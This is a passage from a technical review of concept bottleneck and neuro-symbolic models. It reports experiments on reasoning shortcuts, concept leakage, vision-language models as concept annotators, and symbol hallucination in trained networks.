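| Deep Symbolic Learning | 96 / 98 / 100 | 94 / 7 / 52 |
| Its probabilistic version | 91 / 92 / 90 | 99 / 7 / 50 |
| The probabilistic version with BEARS | 76 / 87 / 67 | 99 / 30 / 36 |

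The concept score of 7 is what a model gets if it learns only whether each digit is odd or even. Such a model uses only two values, so it can match at most two of the ten digits. Those two digits each have an F1 score of 33, because the predicted value is right in one of five cases. The other eight score 0, so the average is 6.7. Both versions of Deep Symbolic Learning have a collapse score of 0.80, which also corresponds to using two values out of ten.

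On addition, the bottleneck model did this well only with a small entropy term. Without it, the model still scored 98 on the sums but only 74 on the digits and 37 on the rule, although the task has no joint shortcuts. This is possibly because a bottleneck layer can carry extra information in intermediate concept probabilities. The theorem excludes this only for layers that satisfy extremality.

The researchers then held out the pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one for testing. They tried supervising the bottleneck model in two ways, by annotating the digits and by training the inference layer directly on true digits and their labels. The figures are label scores.

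| Digits annotated | Rule supervised | Familiar pairs | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 99 | 1 |
| no | yes | 99 | 1 |
| yes | no | 97 | 40 |
| yes | yes | 97 | 97 |

All the unseen pairs have odd sums, so a score of 1 means the model called nearly all of them even. Full concept annotation, the most reliable remedy under fixed rules, was not enough on its own, because the learned rule could still be wrong on cases the data did not cover.

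A few annotations helped even less. In a version of this experiment with two annotated digits, the concept score was still 7 and the collapse score 0.80. The researchers annotated 3 and 4 first. An odd and an even digit are the worst possible pair for this task, because a network can satisfy both annotations by reading every odd digit as a 3 and every even digit as a 4.

Reconstruction, entropy and contrastive learning did not improve the concept or rule scores on parity, either separately or together, although contrastive learning did reduce collapse. In theory, preventing collapse rules out every deterministic joint shortcut in the complete parity data, since each one merges at least two digits. But a network can still use all ten values without giving each digit its own, for instance by assigning some handwritten 4s to one value and others to another. The self-explainable network shows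 the same pattern, with a collapse score of 0.01 and a concept score of only 49.

Results were no better on CLEVR, a task with rendered scenes of two to four objects. The bottleneck model scored 99 on labels, 19 on concepts and 1 on rules.

### Concept labels from vision-language models

A model pretrained on images and captions has already learned to connect words with pictures, so its concept of a pedestrian does not depend on a rule about when to stop. Marconato and colleagues expect such pretraining to work partly like concept supervision and partly like training on many tasks. Several recent bottleneck models therefore replace human annotators with a vision-language model, which compares each image with a description of the concept or answers a question about the image.

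*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared these annotations with human ones, measuring precision (how often a concept is really there when the model reports it) and recall (how often the model reports a concept that is there). On photographs of birds, Grounding DINO, a model that locates described objects, had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90. On celebrity faces, the best annotator was LLaVA, with 0.69 and 0.67. On simple computer-generated 3D shapes, CLIP was best, with only 0.32 and 0.30. The models have surely learned what red and round mean, so the researchers suspect that the artificial images were too unlike the training data.

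A follow-up paper, *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), tested bottleneck models built on such annotations and added a method that uses a few expert labels. The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for labels and concepts. Marking every concept absent would give a concept score of about 45.

| Source of the concepts | 3D shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, all training images | 99 / 99 | 96 / 77 | 69 / 86 |
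| CLIP (label-free bottleneck model) | 96 / 57 | 99 / 58 | 67 / 48 |
| Grounding DINO | 49 / 54 | 98 / 54 | 60 / 79 |
| Experts, 340 images | 94 / 77 | 90 / 60 | 63 / 70 |
| CLIP's image features and 340 expert-labelled images | 99 / 91 | 98 / 69 | 80 / 82 |

The model that learned from CLIP's annotations matched or nearly matched the fully supervised one on label accuracy in all three tasks, but its concepts were far worse. This looks like a reasoning shortcut, but the errors were already in CLIP's annotations. The concepts are learned from those annotations before the label layer is trained, so the labels cannot have distorted them.

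The label layer can still predict well because the concept scores are continuous and carry information beyond the concepts they are named after, a problem called leakage. In an example from the 2025 paper, a model that predicts a celebrity's gender uses its score for "young" to encode the name of a basketball team on a shirt.

The method in the last row of the table uses CLIP's embedding of each image, the list of numbers CLIP computes for it, instead of CLIP's concept annotations. A Gaussian process, a statistical model, then predicts the concepts of a new image from expert-labelled images with similar embeddings. On the 3D shapes, 340 labelled images, less than 1 per cent of the training set, were enough to raise the concept score from 57 to 91. The embeddings evidently contained much better information about the concepts than the annotations did. The method still needs experts to label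 images, and on faces its concept score remained below that of full supervision.

### Symbols that are not in the input

A pretrained model can also replace the concept extractor. The developer prompts it to list the concepts, and an ordinary program computes the answer from them. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with training a network through the program. The trained systems were more accurate on handwritten sums, handwritten formulas and leaf identification, while the prompted systems were more accurate on questions about family relations and 3D scenes.

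Stein and colleagues then examined how the trained networks had reached their answers. In the leaf task, a decision tree from a forestry database identifies the plant from the leaf's edge, shape and texture. For one leaf, the prompted model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) labeled the edge smooth, which led to the wrong species. The trained network labeled it finely serrated, which led to the right species, although the photograph doesn't clearly show serration. The researchers call this symbol hallucination, where the network reports symbols that do not appear to be present and the program turns them into the correct output.

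They looked at the questions that the trained network answered correctly and Gemini did not. The network's symbols were right in none of these cases for family relations, 14 per cent for 3D scenes and 16 per cent for leaves. For the leaves, the researchers asked people to judge the symbols. They rejected 59 per cent of the network's edge types and 60 per cent of its shapes, and agreed so little about texture that the photographs probably don't show it well enough. These percentages come from cases chosen because Gemini had failed, so they overstate how often the networks hallucinate in general. They do suggest that the networks' advantage on these questions came mostly from wrong symbols. (The 2026 survey attributes symbol hallucination to prompted language models, but in these experiments it occurred in the trained networks.)

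Symbol hallucination includes reasoning shortcuts, where the program is correct and the true symbols would also have produced the right answer. It also includes cases where the program is flawed and only wrong symbols produce the right answer. Suppose the driving rule omits stop signs. If a scene contains only a stop sign, the true concepts are "no red light" and "no pedestrian", so the rule gives "go". The label is "stop", and the extractor can fit it only by predicting a red light or a pedestrian that is not there.

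If the program is correct, concept annotations can favour the true extractor without lowering label accuracy. If the program is flawed, the true extractor has a lower likelihood than the hallucinating one, so annotations conflict with the labels and developers have to correct the program. They can check for this by running the program on a few examples with annotated concepts and seeing whether it gives wrong labels for the true concepts.

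Prompting removes the cause of both problems, because the task's labels never change the model. In one of the family questions, Gemini extracted the correct relations, but the program could not derive an answer from them. The trained network output an unsupported fact, that Benjamin was Timothy's son, and answered correctly. The prompted system's failure was more useful to a developer than the network's correct answer, because it exposed the gap in the program. The cause of both problems would return if developers later fine-tuned the pretrained model on labels through the same program.

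### Results from 2026

The remaining errors of a prompted model are ordinary mistakes in recognising concepts, and newer models still make them. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) used a multimodal language model to annotate bird photographs. The model's annotations matched the human labels in 74 per cent of cases when it was given one image at a time, and in 69 per cent when it was given many in a grid, which is cheaper. The human labels are known to be noisy, so some of the disagreements may be the human annotators' mistakes.

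*See, Symbolize, Act* (2026) tested whether vision-language models play video games better if they first extract symbols, such as object positions, from the screen. Accurate symbols consistently helped when combined with the image. Symbols the models extracted themselves helped only models that could extract them accurately, and this varied with the game.

Even a correctly named concept may not come from the right part of the image. *VIGOR* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) compared the image regions that 26 open models attended to with the regions that actually show each concept. The best model pointed to the right region for 38.7 per cent of the concepts, against 5.7 per cent for random pointing. In one example, a model correctly mentions traffic lights while attending to something else. Attention is only a rough guide to what a model relies on, so a low score does not prove that the concept is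 wrong. Still, these results make a correct word in a description weak evidence that the model has recognised the object.

None of these studies covers the strongest closed models of late 2026, which may annotate concepts considerably better. Annotation quality also varied so much between birds, faces and simple shapes that a good result on one kind of image is weak evidence about another. Developers who want to use a pretrained model for street scenes would have to check its concepts against human annotations of street scenes.
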